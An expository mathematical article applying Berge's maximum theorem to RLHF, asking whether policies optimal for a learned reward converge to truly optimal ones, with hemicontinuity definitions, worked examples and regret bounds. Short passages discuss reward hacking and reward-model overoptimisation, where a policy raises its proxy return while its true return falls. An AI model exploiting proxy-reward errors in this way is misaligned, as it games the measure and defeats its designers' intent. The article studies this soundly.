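# Berge's Maximum Theorem and Proxy Rewards: Does a Better Reward Model Lead to Truly Optimal Policies?

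## What is the question, and what would count as convergence?

Berge's maximum theorem describes how the set of best choices in an optimisation problem changes when the objective changes slightly. Developers often train an AI system to maximise a learned reward, a score that only approximates the true reward they have in mind, and then work to improve the approximation. The theorem bears on whether systems that maximise the learned reward come closer to truly optimal behaviour as that reward comes closer to the true one. The answer depends a good deal on what "closer" means, and for behaviour it can mean at least four things.

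### From human comparisons to a policy

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they ask people to choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and they train a reward model on these choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single score. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model from the first step so that its responses score highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established this procedure in 2022, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

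The passage from comparisons to numbers rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If r(y) is the score of response y, the model puts the probability that a person picks y over y′ at

P(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a response that scores 1 higher than the other has about a 73% chance. The reward model is trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data.

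This formula uses only differences between scores, so comparisons cannot determine their absolute level. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions produce the same comparisons and the same optimal policy if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt. Their result is for training with a penalty for drifting from a starting model, but it also holds for maximisation without the penalty, because the extra term changes the score of every response to a prompt by the same amount. So before we can say that a learned reward approaches the true one, we have to choose a convention, such as setting the score of a reference response to each prompt to zero.

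In tasks with many steps, comparisons leave more of the reward undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) can reveal. If the labels have Bradley–Terry noise, the comparisons determine the reward except for terms that add up to the same constant along every trajectory and the rewards of transitions that never occur. Neither exception changes which policies are optimal. The noise helps because a labeller who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the trajectories, not how far apart their total rewards are, and when chance affects outcomes, the order alone may not determine the best policy. All of this assumes that people choose as the model describes, which is unlikely to be exactly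 true.

Let R be the true reward, which scores behaviour as the designers intend, and let R_1, R_2, R_3 and so on be a sequence of learned rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the same distinction: the designers' preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates them. Refining the proxy means moving along the sequence, with more comparisons, better labels or a larger reward model at each step.

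Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of such a sequence, using a large reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses and the large model labelled the better response in each pair. They then trained a much smaller reward model on these labels and a new policy against the small model. The policies' exploitation of errors in the small model tended to decrease from round to round. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth. The mathematical question is what follows for the policies if this trend continues without end and the learned rewards do approach R.

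### The definitions

A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step choice. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution of starting states, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less.

Language models fit this description in two ways. Lambert treats a prompt and its complete response as a one-step episode, so discounting plays no role. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. Because the vocabulary is finite and the length is capped, there are finitely many states and actions, which simplifies the mathematics.

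A policy π gives, for each state, the probability π(a | s) of each action. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

J_R(π) = E[ R(s_0, a_0) + γ R(s_1, a_1) + γ² R(s_2, a_2) + … ].

The subscript matters, since the same policy has one return under R and another under R_n. The optimal-policy set contains every policy with the highest return:

Π*(R) = { π : J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π′) for every policy π′ }.

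Xu's version of this set is slightly narrower because it requires an optimal action in every state, including states the policy never reaches. Those unreached states don't affect the return from the starting states.

Regret is the true return that a policy gives up:

Reg(π) = max J_R − J_R(π),

where the maximum runs over all policies. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π belongs to Π*(R).

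Two numbers measure how far a learned reward is from the true one. The uniform error is the largest discrepancy anywhere,

e_n = max |R_n(s, a) − R(s, a)| over all states and actions,

with a supremum in place of the maximum if there are infinitely many. The average error is the expected discrepancy on the data distribution D, the mix of states and actions on which developers train or test the reward model:

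E_D |R_n(s, a) − R(s, a)|.

The average error is never larger than the uniform error and can be far smaller. Both measure how well the reward model predicts the true reward. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues for looking beyond prediction error, because optimising a policy against the learned reward changes which responses the reward model has to score. The paper therefore measures success by the true reward that the resulting policy earns. Regret is also based on that reward.

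### One prompt, three responses

The example used throughout has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. A and B are correct answers in different words, and C is wrong. Their true rewards are 1, 1 and 0. C's reward is zero by convention, since the baseline is arbitrary.

A policy here is three probabilities that add up to 1. Its return is J_R(π) = π(A) + π(B), so its regret is π(C), the probability of the wrong answer. A and B tie, so the optimal-policy set consists of all policies with π(C) = 0: always A, always B, and every mixture of the two.

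Now let the learned rewards be

R_n(A) = 1 + (−1)^n / n, R_n(B) = 1, R_n(C) = 0.

The only error is in the score of A, which is too low when n is odd and too high when n is even. The uniform error is 1/n, which tends to zero.

| n | R_n(A) | R_n(B) | R_n(C) | Uniform error | Best response under R_n | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | A | 0 |
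| 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | B | 0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | A | 0 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | A | 0 |

Ordinary sampling noise has much the same effect as the alternating sign, so the example is less contrived than it may look. Suppose that 1,000 people compare A with B. Since the two are equally good, the expected split is 500 to 500, and a typical sample misses it by about 16. A Bradley–Terry fit to a split of 516 to 484 puts the difference in reward at about 0.06. With 100,000 comparisons, the typical error falls to about 0.006, but its sign is no more predictable. Each response is still equally likely to come out ahead in a new sample, and the chance of an exact tie is only about 1 in 400.

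### Four things that "the policies converge" may mean

For each n, let π_n ∈ Π*(R_n) be a policy that maximises the learned reward R_n. We define the distance between two policies as half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, in the state where this sum is largest. The policies "always A" and "always B" are then at distance 1, the maximum, and the even mixture is at distance 1/2 from each. The claim that the policies converge could mean any of the following.

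1. Regret vanishes: Reg(π_n) tends to zero.
2. The policies approach the true optima: the distance from π_n to the nearest member of Π*(R) tends to zero.
3. The policies settle: there is a single policy π such that the distance from π_n to π tends to zero.
4. The whole set comes right: Π*(R_n) approaches Π*(R) in both directions, so that every learned optimum has a true optimum close by and every true optimum has a learned optimum close by, with the worst distance tending to zero in each case.

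In the running example, regret is zero for every n because no π_n puts any probability on C. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) relies on the same fact in a proof about the minimum regret a learner must incur. In that proof, a wrong choice between two actions adds regret equal to the probability of the situation times the difference in true reward. At a tie that difference is zero, so either action is optimal and neither adds regret. The policies in the running example also trivially approach the true optima, since always A and always B both belong to Π*(R).

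The learned policies π_n do not converge. The policy is always B for odd n and always A for even n, so consecutive policies are at distance 1 however small the error has become. The sets of optimal policies do not converge either. Π*(R_n) contains exactly one policy for every n, while Π*(R) contains a continuum. For even n, the only learned optimum is always A, and the equally good policy of always answering B is as far from it as a policy can be. Every learned optimum is a true optimum, but most true optima have no learned optimum near them.

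Policies can settle without recovering the whole set of optima, and vice versa. If R_n(A) in the example is changed to 1 + 1/n for every n, the learned optimum is always A, so the policies settle, but B never appears among the learned optima. If instead R_n equals R exactly, the set is correct from the start, but a maximiser may choose A one time and B the next. A fixed selection rule prevents this switching. Marklund and colleagues, for example, list the possible outcome distributions in advance and choose the earliest on the list among those that tie for best. Such a rule doesn't help with the alternating rewards in the table, because every R_n there has a unique best response and so there are no ties to break.

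With finitely many states and actions, regret vanishes exactly when the policies approach the set of true optima, Π*(R). Return varies continuously with the policy, so regret goes to zero as the policies approach Π*(R). Conversely, suppose regret vanished while infinitely many of the policies stayed at least a fixed distance from Π*(R). A subsequence of those policies would converge to a policy with zero regret. That limit would be a true optimum but would also lie at least that distance from every true optimum, which is impossible. The equivalence holds only in the limit, so a policy with small regret can still be far from Π*(R). If the true reward of B were 0.999 instead of 1, always answering B would have a regret of only 0.001 but would be at distance 1 from the only optimal policy.

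The differences among the four claims matter more for some uses of the system than for others. The alternation between A and B is harmless by definition to someone who cares only about true reward. It matters more to someone who has tested version 99 of a product and wants to predict how version 100 will behave, and more still if R omits something that distinguishes A from B.

All four claims concern policies that fully maximise the learned reward. They don't cover the changes of policy that training makes along the way, which are the subject of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* by Skalse, Howe and colleagues. The paper calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. It proves that, over all stochastic policies, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank the policies identically or one of them gives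 every policy the same return. The learned and true rewards in the running example are hackable at every n. At n = 10, A has a learned reward of 1.1, and moving from always answering B to answering A 95% of the time and C the other 5% raises the learned return from 1 to 1.045 but lowers the true return from 1 to 0.95. A policy that fully maximised R_10 would always answer A, and its true return would be 1.

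So policies can do badly along the way and still reach a good end point. Berge's theorem is about the end points, and the following sections use it to decide which of the four claims hold and under what conditions.

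## What does Berge's theorem say, and how is it put in terms of sequences?

Berge's theorem concerns a family of maximisation problems, one for each value of some parameter. With learned rewards, the parameter is the reward function, and the problem for each reward R is to find the policies with the highest return.

### The theorem

Wilkins (2024) proves the following version in *Correspondences and Hemicontinuity*, a set of university lecture notes. Let x be the parameter and y the choice, both of them points in ordinary Euclidean space. Let Γ(x) be the set of choices available at x, and let f(x, y) be the quantity to maximise. Γ is a correspondence, a map that assigns a set to each input. The maximum value and the set of maximisers are

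v(x) = max { f(x, y) : y ∈ Γ(x) }, M(x) = { y ∈ Γ(x) : f(x, y) = v(x) }.

The theorem has three hypotheses:

1. The objective f is jointly continuous: f(x_n, y_n) tends to f(x, y) whenever x_n tends to x and y_n tends to y.
2. Every feasible set Γ(x) is non-empty and compact. In Euclidean space, a set is compact exactly when it is closed (it contains the limits of its convergent sequences) and bounded.
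3. The correspondence Γ is continuous, which means that it is both upper and lower hemicontinuous. The definitions follow below. A feasible set that never changes meets both conditions trivially.

Then v is continuous, every M(x) is non-empty and compact, and M is upper hemicontinuous. The theorem requires Γ to be lower hemicontinuous but does not guarantee that M is.

Compactness ensures that a best choice exists. If the choices were all the numbers below 1 and larger were better, no choice would be best. Joint continuity is also needed, because f can be continuous in x for each fixed y, and in y for each fixed x, without being continuous when both change together. Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1, and let f(x, y) = 2xy/(x² + y²) + y/2, with f(0, 0) = 0. At x = 0 the first term vanishes, so the best choice is y = 1, with value 1/2. For small positive x the best choice is near y = x, with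 a value slightly above 1. As x shrinks to zero, the best choice tends to 0 and the maximum value tends to 1, but at x = 0 the best choice jumps to 1 and the maximum value drops to 1/2.

The theorem translates into the language of rewards and policies as follows.

| General theorem | Learned rewards |
|---|---|
| Parameter x | Reward function R |
| Choice y | Policy π |
| Feasible set Γ(x) | All policies, whatever R is |
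| Objective f(x, y) | Return J_R(π) |
| Maximum value v(x) | Highest return under R |
| Set of maximisers M(x) | Optimal-policy set Π*(R) |

With finitely many states and actions, all three hypotheses hold. A reward function is a finite list of numbers, and R_n tends to R exactly when the uniform error e_n tends to zero. A policy is a finite list of probabilities that add up to 1 in each state, and the set of all such lists is closed and bounded. This set doesn't depend on the reward.

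Joint continuity of the return takes a short calculation. Suppose that R_n tends to R and π_n tends to π. Replacing R_n by R changes the reward at each step by at most e_n, so it changes the discounted sum by at most e_n(1 + γ + γ² + …) = e_n/(1 − γ). Therefore

|J_{R_n}(π_n) − J_R(π)| ≤ e_n/(1 − γ) + |J_R(π_n) − J_R(π)|.

The last term also tends to zero. The expected reward over the first T steps is a polynomial in the action probabilities, so it is continuous. The later steps contribute at most γ^T max|R|/(1 − γ), which we can make as small as we like by choosing T large enough.

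In the example with responses A, B and C, the highest learned return is 1 for odd n and 1 + 1/n for even n. It tends to the highest true return, 1, as the theorem requires, even though the policy that earns it keeps alternating between B and A.

### Berge, Debreu and the economists

The French mathematician Claude Berge published the theorem in 1959 in *Espaces topologiques: fonctions multivoques*, and an English translation appeared in 1963. Berge had come to the subject from game theory, the topic of his doctoral thesis and of an earlier book. In *Historical Note on Berge's Maximum Theorem*, Wilkins (2018) points out that the objective in Berge's printed statement depends only on the choice, so the parameter affects only the feasible set, but the proof begins by treating the objective as a continuous function of both the choice and the parameter. The difference is essential for learned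 rewards, where the feasible set stays fixed and only the objective changes.

Gérard Debreu included the theorem in *Theory of Value*, a monograph on economic equilibrium that also came out in 1959. In Debreu's reading, x is an economic agent's environment, Γ(x) is the set of actions available in that environment, and f is the agent's gain. Debreu told readers that proving the continuity of the maximum gain "should not be attempted".

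Consumer demand is the standard application. In *Correspondences*, Oyama (2025) takes prices p and wealth w as the parameter and the affordable bundles of goods, those with p · x ≤ w, as the feasible set. If all prices and wealth are positive and the consumer's utility is continuous, the theorem implies that the set of best affordable bundles is upper hemicontinuous in prices and wealth. The usual proofs that an economy has an equilibrium need this property because they rely on fixed-point theorems for correspondences, such as Kakutani's, that assume it. *The Yannelis-Prabhakar Theorem on Upper Semi-Continuous Selections in Paracompact Spaces* (2020) lists two major applications of Berge's theorem, which are proving that an equilibrium exists and studying how the set of equilibria varies with the data of the economy.

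The theorem has also been used in sequential decision problems. Neufeld, Sester and Šikić (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes under Model Uncertainty*, consider an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly and plans for the worst case. They use Berge's theorem to show that each one-step problem has an optimal action and a worst-case transition law, then build the policy for the whole problem from these one-step solutions.

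### Upper and lower hemicontinuity

A set is open if, for each of its points, it also contains every point within some small distance. Let Φ be a correspondence and p a value of its input.

- Φ is *upper hemicontinuous* at p if, for every open set V that contains all of Φ(p), there is a δ > 0 such that V contains all of Φ(x) whenever x is within δ of p.
- Φ is *lower hemicontinuous* at p if, for every open set V that contains at least one point of Φ(p), there is a δ > 0 such that V contains at least one point of Φ(x) whenever x is within δ of p.

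If every Φ(x) is a single point, both definitions reduce to the ordinary continuity of a function. They come apart when the sets have more than one point, as two correspondences from Wilkins illustrate:

F(x) = [1, 2] for x < 0 and [0, 3] for x ≥ 0;

G(x) = [1, 2] for x ≤ 0 and [0, 3] for x > 0.

F and G differ only at zero. F is upper hemicontinuous there, because every open set that contains [0, 3] also contains [1, 2]. It isn't lower hemicontinuous there, because the open interval from 0 to 1/2 contains points of F(0) but no points of F(x) for any negative x. G is lower hemicontinuous at zero, because every open set that meets [1, 2] also meets [0, 3]. It isn't upper hemicontinuous there, because the open interval from 1/2 to 5/2 contains all of G(0) but doesn't contain all of G(x) for any positive x.

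*The Theorem of the Maximum* (Torres, 2014) explains that upper hemicontinuity rules out an "implosion", where the set at p is suddenly smaller than the sets nearby, and lower hemicontinuity rules out an "explosion", where the set at p is suddenly larger. F explodes at zero and G implodes. Because Berge's theorem guarantees only upper hemicontinuity for the set of maximisers, it allows that set to explode at a particular parameter value.

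Another example from Wilkins, like the reward problem, has a fixed feasible set and a changing objective. The feasible set is the square of points (x, y) with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the objective is ux + vy, where (u, v) is a direction on the unit circle. When v is positive, the only maximiser is the top right corner if u is positive and the top left corner if u is negative, while the whole top edge is optimal if u = 0. In the example with three responses, the policies form a triangle instead of a square, and the edge consists of the mixtures of A and B. The true reward corresponds to the direction in which the whole edge is optimal, and each learned reward tilts that direction slightly towards one corner or the other.

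Terminology varies across the literature. Oyama writes "semi-continuous" for what others call "hemicontinuous". Berge's "upper semi-continuous" also required compact values, and Debreu's definition is the closed-graph condition discussed below. According to a footnote that Wilkins quotes from a standard reference work, economists have used five slightly different definitions of upper semicontinuity.

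### The same conditions in terms of sequences

Limits are easier to work with than open sets for a sequence of learned rewards. Both definitions have an equivalent in terms of sequences.

Π* is upper hemicontinuous at R with Π*(R) compact if and only if, whenever R_n tends to R and each π_n is optimal for R_n, some subsequence of π_n converges to a policy that is optimal for R.

Π* is **lower hemicontinuous** at R exactly when, for every policy π optimal for R and every sequence R_n that converges to R, there are policies π_n optimal for R_n that converge to π.

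The condition for upper hemicontinuity must hold for every choice of optimal policies π_n. Lower hemicontinuity only requires that, for each target π, some suitable choice of π_n exists.

The sequence condition for upper hemicontinuity is equivalent to the open-set definition. Suppose first that the open-set definition holds, that R_n tends to R, and that each π_n is optimal for R_n. For any ε > 0, the policies within ε of Π*(R) form an open set containing Π*(R), so π_n is in that set for all large n. The distance from π_n to Π*(R) therefore tends to zero. Let z_n be the point of Π*(R) nearest to π_n. Since Π*(R) is compact, some subsequence of z_n converges to a point of Π*(R), and the corresponding π_n converge to the same point. Conversely, suppose the open-set definition fails. Then there are an open set V containing Π*(R), rewards R_n that tend to R, and policies π_n optimal for R_n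 that all lie outside V. No subsequence of these policies can converge to a point in V, so none converges to a member of Π*(R). Compactness of Π*(R) follows from applying the sequence condition with every R_n equal to R.

The condition for upper hemicontinuity must refer to a subsequence because the whole sequence may not converge. In the three-response example, the sequence B, A, B, A, … has no limit, though its odd-numbered and even-numbered terms each converge to a true optimum. One can instead state the condition for the whole sequence by requiring that the distance from π_n to Π*(R) tend to zero.

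The sources word lower hemicontinuity differently. Wilkins requires policies π_n along the whole sequence, as above, while Neufeld and colleagues require only a subsequence of the R_n with optimal policies that converge to π. Oyama states that the two requirements are equivalent, although the second looks weaker. They are equivalent because both must hold for every sequence R_n that tends to R. Suppose the whole-sequence version fails for some π and some R_n. Then there is an ε > 0 such that, for infinitely many n, no policy in Π*(R_n) is within ε of π. Those R_n form a sequence that also tends to R, and none of its subsequences has optimal policies that converge to π. So the subsequence version fails as well.

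The subsequence version must hold for every sequence of rewards that tends to R, so testing it on a single sequence is not enough. In the three-response example, lower hemicontinuity fails for "always A", even though that policy is the limit of learned optima along the even values of n. The rewards with odd n also form a sequence that tends to R, and for every one of them the only optimal policy is "always B".

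In *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping*, Cotrina, Fierro and López (2026) study approximations of this kind using a sequence of objectives instead of a single parametrised one. They describe how a sequence of sets behaves in the limit with an outer limit and an inner limit. The outer limit contains the limit of every convergent subsequence of points drawn from the sets, while the inner limit contains only the limits of full sequences. Under upper hemicontinuity, the outer limit of Π*(R_n) lies inside Π*(R), and under lower hemicontinuity, Π*(R) lies inside the inner limit. For the rewards in the example, the outer limit contains only "always A" and "always B", the inner limit is empty, and Π*(R) is the whole edge between the two policies. Their result for maximisers, like Berge's, concerns only the outer limit.

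### Closed graphs

The graph of a correspondence Φ is the set of all pairs (x, y) with y ∈ Φ(x). The graph is closed if y ∈ Φ(x) whenever x_n tends to x, y_n tends to y, and each y_n ∈ Φ(x_n). When Φ maps each reward function to its set of optimal policies, a closed graph means that if R_n tends to R, π_n is optimal for R_n, and π_n tends to π, then π is optimal for R.

The definition of a closed graph resembles the sequential condition for upper hemicontinuity, but it assumes that the y_n converge, so it places no condition on sequences that don't. In the condition for upper hemicontinuity, the existence of a convergent subsequence is part of the conclusion. If all the sets Φ(x) lie in one compact set, the two conditions are equivalent, because every sequence in a compact set has a convergent subsequence. Debreu assumed a compact range, so he could use the closed graph as his definition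 of upper hemicontinuity.

Without compactness, a function can have a closed graph and still be discontinuous, because its values can go to infinity. Wilkins gives the example of the function equal to 1/x for x > 0 and to 0 for x ≤ 0. Its graph is closed, since it consists of half a line and one branch of a hyperbola, but the function is not continuous at zero. Along x_n = 1/n its values are 1, 2, 3 and so on, which have no limit, so the closed-graph condition does not apply to this sequence.

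The same thing can happen to maximisers. Let y range over all numbers from 0 upwards, let x ≥ 0, and maximise f(x, y) = −y(xy − 1)². This objective is never positive. At x = 0 it equals −y, so the only maximiser is y = 0. For x > 0 it is zero at both y = 0 and y = 1/x, so both are maximisers. The objective is jointly continuous, the feasible set never changes, the maximum value is always zero and the graph of the maximisers is closed. But the maximiser y = 1/x tends to infinity as x tends to zero, so upper hemicontinuity fails at x = 0. Compactness is the only hypothesis of Berge's theorem that this example violates, and extensions of the theorem to non-compact sets must replace it with another condition.

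The equivalence holds under a weaker condition than compactness of the range. Oyama shows that, when the range is closed, a closed graph is enough for upper hemicontinuity if the sets Φ(x) for x near each point all lie in some bounded region. In the other direction, an upper hemicontinuous correspondence has a closed graph if its values are closed sets. This can fail if the values aren't closed. For example, a correspondence whose value is always the open interval from 0 to 1 is upper hemicontinuous because it never changes, but its graph isn't closed.

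### One-sided distance and Hausdorff distance

There are two natural ways to measure how far one set is from another, and hemicontinuity separates them. In *The measurability of set-valued functions*, Barbati, Beer and Hess define the excess of a set K over a set L as

e(K, L) = sup { dist(y, L) : y ∈ K },

where dist(y, L) is the distance from y to the nearest part of L. The excess shows how far one can get from L while staying in K. It isn't symmetric, and if K is a subset of L, then e(K, L) = 0 however much larger L is. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of e(K, L) and e(L, K), so it is small only if each set lies close to the other.

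For compact sets of maximisers, upper hemicontinuity at R means exactly that the excess of the new set over the old, e(Π*(R_n), Π*(R)), tends to zero whenever R_n tends to R. Lower hemicontinuity means that the excess of the old set over the new, e(Π*(R), Π*(R_n)), tends to zero. Berge's theorem gives only upper hemicontinuity, so it doesn't guarantee convergence in Hausdorff distance, which requires both.

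In the three-response example, for every n, the excess of the new set over the old is 0 and the excess of the old set over the new is 1. The Hausdorff distance therefore stays at 1 while the uniform error shrinks to zero.

Upper hemicontinuity is enough for both when R has a single optimal policy. Every policy optimal for R_n must then approach that one. Since Π*(R_n) is never empty, the optimal policy for R always has a learned optimum nearby, so the Hausdorff distance also tends to zero.

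### The proof, and where it stops

The proof that Π* has a closed graph takes four steps. Suppose R_n converges to R, each π_n is optimal for R_n, and π_n converges to π.

1. Pick any policy π′ as a competitor. Because π_n is optimal for R_n, we have J_{R_n}(π_n) ≥ J_{R_n}(π′).
2. Let n grow. By joint continuity, the left side tends to J_R(π) and the right side tends to J_R(π′).
3. An inequality with ≥ survives the passage to the limit, so J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π′).
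4. The competitor was arbitrary, so π is optimal for R.

Π* has a closed graph and the set of all policies is compact, so Π* is upper hemicontinuous. Π*(R) is non-empty because a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. Setting R_n = R in the four steps shows that Π*(R) is closed, and a closed subset of a compact set is compact. The maximum return is continuous because changing R to R_n changes every policy's return by at most e_n/(1 − γ), and so changes the maximum by at most that much.

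When the feasible set also changes with the parameter, the argument needs Γ to be both upper and lower hemicontinuous. Upper hemicontinuity and compact values ensure that the limit π is feasible. The competitor π′ is feasible at the limit but may not be feasible for any R_n, so step 1 instead compares each π_n with a competitor that is feasible for R_n, chosen so that these competitors converge to π′. Lower hemicontinuity guarantees that such competitors exist.

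Two examples based on Torres show what goes wrong otherwise. Both use the objective 1 − (x − y)², so the ideal choice is y = x.

- Let the feasible set be {0} for every x except x = 1, where it explodes to the interval [0, 1]. Near x = 1 the only possible choice is 0, with a value close to zero. At x = 1 the choice y = 1 becomes available and the value jumps up to 1. The nearby maximisers all equal 0, which is not a maximiser at x = 1.
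- Let the feasible set be the interval from x − 1 to x + 1 for every x except x = 1, where it implodes to {0}. The maximisers near x = 1 are y = x, and they tend to 1, which is no longer feasible there. The value drops from 1 to 0.

*Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) states the theorem so that the roles of upper and lower hemicontinuity are separate. If the feasible sets are upper hemicontinuous, non-empty and compact, maximisers exist and the maximum value cannot suddenly fall at the limit, as it does in the implosion. If the feasible sets are also lower hemicontinuous, the maximum value is continuous and the set of maximisers is upper hemicontinuous.

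A proof of lower hemicontinuity for Π* would have to run in the opposite direction. It would start from a policy π that is optimal for R and look for policies near π that are optimal for R_n. Since changing the reward moves every return by at most e_n/(1 − γ), the inequality J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π′) gives

J_{R_n}(π) ≥ J_{R_n}(π′) − 2e_n/(1 − γ) for every policy π′.

So π is almost optimal for R_n, and gets closer to optimal as the error shrinks. But the proof needs a policy close to π that is exactly optimal for R_n, and a small shortfall in return doesn't guarantee that one exists. In the three-response example with odd n, "always A" falls short of the best return under R_n by only 1/n, but the only optimal policy for R_n is "always B", which is at distance 1 from "always A".

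The obstacle is step 3, which can't be reversed. If J_R(π) were strictly greater than J_R(π′), then π would also beat π′ under R_n for all large n. When the two values are equal, as they are for A and B, an arbitrarily small error can put either policy ahead, so the limit doesn't determine which one is ahead under R_n.

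## What does upper hemicontinuity guarantee as the reward model improves?

With finitely many states and actions, Berge's theorem applies to learned rewards without any extra condition on the reward model. Xu points out that for language models, the usual assumption that the reward is continuous holds automatically, because every function on a finite set is continuous. So if the uniform error e_n tends to zero, so do the regret and the distance from the learned optimum π_n to the nearest true optimum.

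This conclusion depends on the return varying continuously with the policy. Cotrina and colleagues show what can happen without this continuity, using an objective on the numbers from 0 to 1 that equals 1 at every rational number and 0 everywhere else. Suppose every approximation equals this objective exactly. The numbers 0.7, 0.707, 0.7071 and so on are all rational, so they are all maximisers, but they converge to 1/√2, which is irrational and has the value 0. This can't happen with policies, because a small change in the action probabilities changes the return only slightly.

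Upper hemicontinuity doesn't specify how small the error must be for the learned optima to be good. We need explicit bounds to determine that, and the first one concerns the values of individual actions.

### How far action values can move

The action value Q_R(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

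Q_R(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max Q_R(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and the expectation over the next state s′. The optimal actions in state s, written A*(s; R), are those with the highest action value.

Now replace R by R_n, and let D be the largest resulting change in any action value. On the right-hand side, the first term changes by at most e_n. The maximum of a list of numbers never changes by more than the numbers themselves do, so the second term changes by at most γD. Hence D ≤ e_n + γD, which rearranges to

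max |Q_{R_n}(s, a) − Q_R(s, a)| ≤ e_n/(1 − γ).

Xu proves this bound for compact sets of states and actions, finite or not, and uses it to show that A*(s; R) is upper hemicontinuous in R. The proof follows the same steps as the one for policies, with actions compared instead of policies. For a language model, this means the set of best next tokens can't suddenly grow to include a token that was far from optimal, though it can suddenly shrink when several tokens tie for best.

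### The regret bound

Regret has a simple bound that requires neither action values nor Berge's theorem. Let π* be optimal for R and π_n optimal for R_n. Adding and subtracting learned returns gives

J_R(π*) − J_R(π_n) = [J_R(π*) − J_{R_n}(π*)] + [J_{R_n}(π*) − J_{R_n}(π_n)] + [J_{R_n}(π_n) − J_R(π_n)].

The first and third brackets each compare the returns of a single policy under two reward functions, so neither exceeds e_n/(1 − γ). The middle bracket is zero or negative, because no policy has a higher learned return than π_n. Therefore

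Reg(π_n) ≤ 2e_n/(1 − γ).

No step uses hemicontinuity of any kind, and the bound holds for each n, not only in the limit. If training is imperfect and the learned return of π_n is δ below the best possible, the middle bracket is at most δ, so the bound on regret rises by δ.

Without further assumptions, the constant 2 can't be improved. Consider a process with one state and two actions, which pay 1 and 1 − 2e at every step. Suppose the learned reward is too low by e for the better action and too high by e for the worse one. Both learned rewards then equal 1 − e, so always taking the worse action is optimal under the learned reward. That policy loses 2e at every step, or 2e/(1 − γ) in total.

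The same argument covers policies that are not optimal for any reward. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove that if one policy's learned return is at least as high as another's, its true return is lower by at most 2e_n/(1 − γ). So if training raises the learned return, it can't lower the true return by more than this amount, whichever policies it starts and ends with. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains the same lemmas, including a version that replaces the uniform error with any other norm of the difference between the rewards, with a different constant.

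How much a given regret matters depends on the range of possible returns. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), and the bound is a fraction 2e_n of that maximum. An error of 0.01 therefore causes a regret of at most 2% of the maximum, whether γ is 0.9 or 0.99. But the difference between the best and the worst policy may be much smaller than 1/(1 − γ), and then the bound may allow the worst policy. In an extreme case from *STARC*, the true reward is a tiny multiple of some function and the proxy is its negative. The two are very close, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. The proxy can't keep reversing the order if the true reward is fixed and the error tends to zero, because the bound shrinks while the range of true returns stays the same.

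### A single true optimum

When R has only one optimal policy, π*, the optimal policies for R_n converge to it. If R_n has several optimal policies, this holds however the developer chooses among them, even at random or by a different rule for each n.

Behaviour in unreached states doesn't affect the return, so uniqueness here means that there is only one optimal way to behave in the states that an optimal policy reaches. As the reward model improves, policies that are optimal for the learned reward converge to that behaviour in those states, but they may do anything elsewhere.

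Xu proves convergence under the stronger assumption that every state has a single optimal action not only for R but for every reward function in some neighbourhood of R. The optimal action is then a function of the reward throughout the neighbourhood, so Xu can use the standard lemma that a single-valued upper hemicontinuous correspondence is a continuous function.

It is enough for R alone to have a unique optimal policy π*, because the open-set definition of upper hemicontinuity does not limit how many optimal policies nearby reward functions have. Take the open set to be all policies within ε of π*. Every reward function close enough to R then has all its optimal policies in that set. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same open-set definition in a version of Berge's theorem for general topological spaces.

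The difference matters when there are infinitely many actions. Let an action be any number a between −1 and 1, and let the problem last one step. Take the rewards

R(a) = −a⁴ and R_n(a) = −(a² − 1/n)².

The only truly optimal action is a = 0. The uniform error is at most 2/n, but every R_n has two optimal actions, 1/√n and −1/√n. Every neighbourhood of R therefore contains reward functions with two optimal actions, so Xu's theorem doesn't apply. Both actions still tend to 0 as n grows, and so does any sequence that switches between them.

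With finitely many states and actions, the stronger assumption adds no further restriction. If R has a single optimal action in every state, that action has a higher value than every other action by some positive amount, and a small enough change in the reward can't close the gap.

### When learned optima are exactly optimal

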